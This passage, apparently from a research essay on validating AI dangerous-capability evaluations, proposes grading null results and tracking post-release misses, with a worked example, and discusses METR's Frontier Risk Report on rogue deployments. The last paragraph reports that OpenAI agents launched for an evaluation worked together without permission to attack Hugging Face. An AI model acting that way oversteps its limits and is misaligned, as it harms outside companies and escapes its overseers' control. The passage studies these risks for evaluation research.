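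Such an experiment would test d much better than r, because no real company's reputation is at stake. Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. To test r, researchers could compare teams' private notes with their published reports, if the evaluators and developers let a trusted outsider see both.

The other check is to track what people find after release. If users or later investigators discover a dangerous ability that a team failed to find, the grader records a miss. Null results with strong grades should have fewer misses than those with weak grades. Suppose that strong grades correspond to a detection rate of 0.8 and weak grades to 0.3, with the usual 20% starting estimate that a hazard exists. Of 50 null results of each kind, about 2.4 of the strong ones and 7.4 of the weak ones would then be wrong. If people eventually discovered only half of the missed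 hazards, the grader would record about one miss for the strong grades and four for the weak ones.

That difference is too small to support much of a conclusion, and 100 graded null results would take years to collect. METR's own list contains only 22 risk assessments since March 2023. Hazards are also found more often in popular models, because more people use and attack those models. And if a developer fixes a flaw that a red team reported, users will never encounter it, so a correct warning may look like a false alarm.

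The Frontier Risk Report has already had one partial test of this kind. Two months after METR published it, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had started those agents for an evaluation, so they weren't quite a rogue deployment in METR's sense. But they worked together, without permission, against a real company. In the author's judgement, this makes METR's warning about small rogue deployments more credible than it was in May. The attack can't be used to test the report's claim that agents in March couldn't sustain a large rogue deployment, because some of the agents in July ran newer models.
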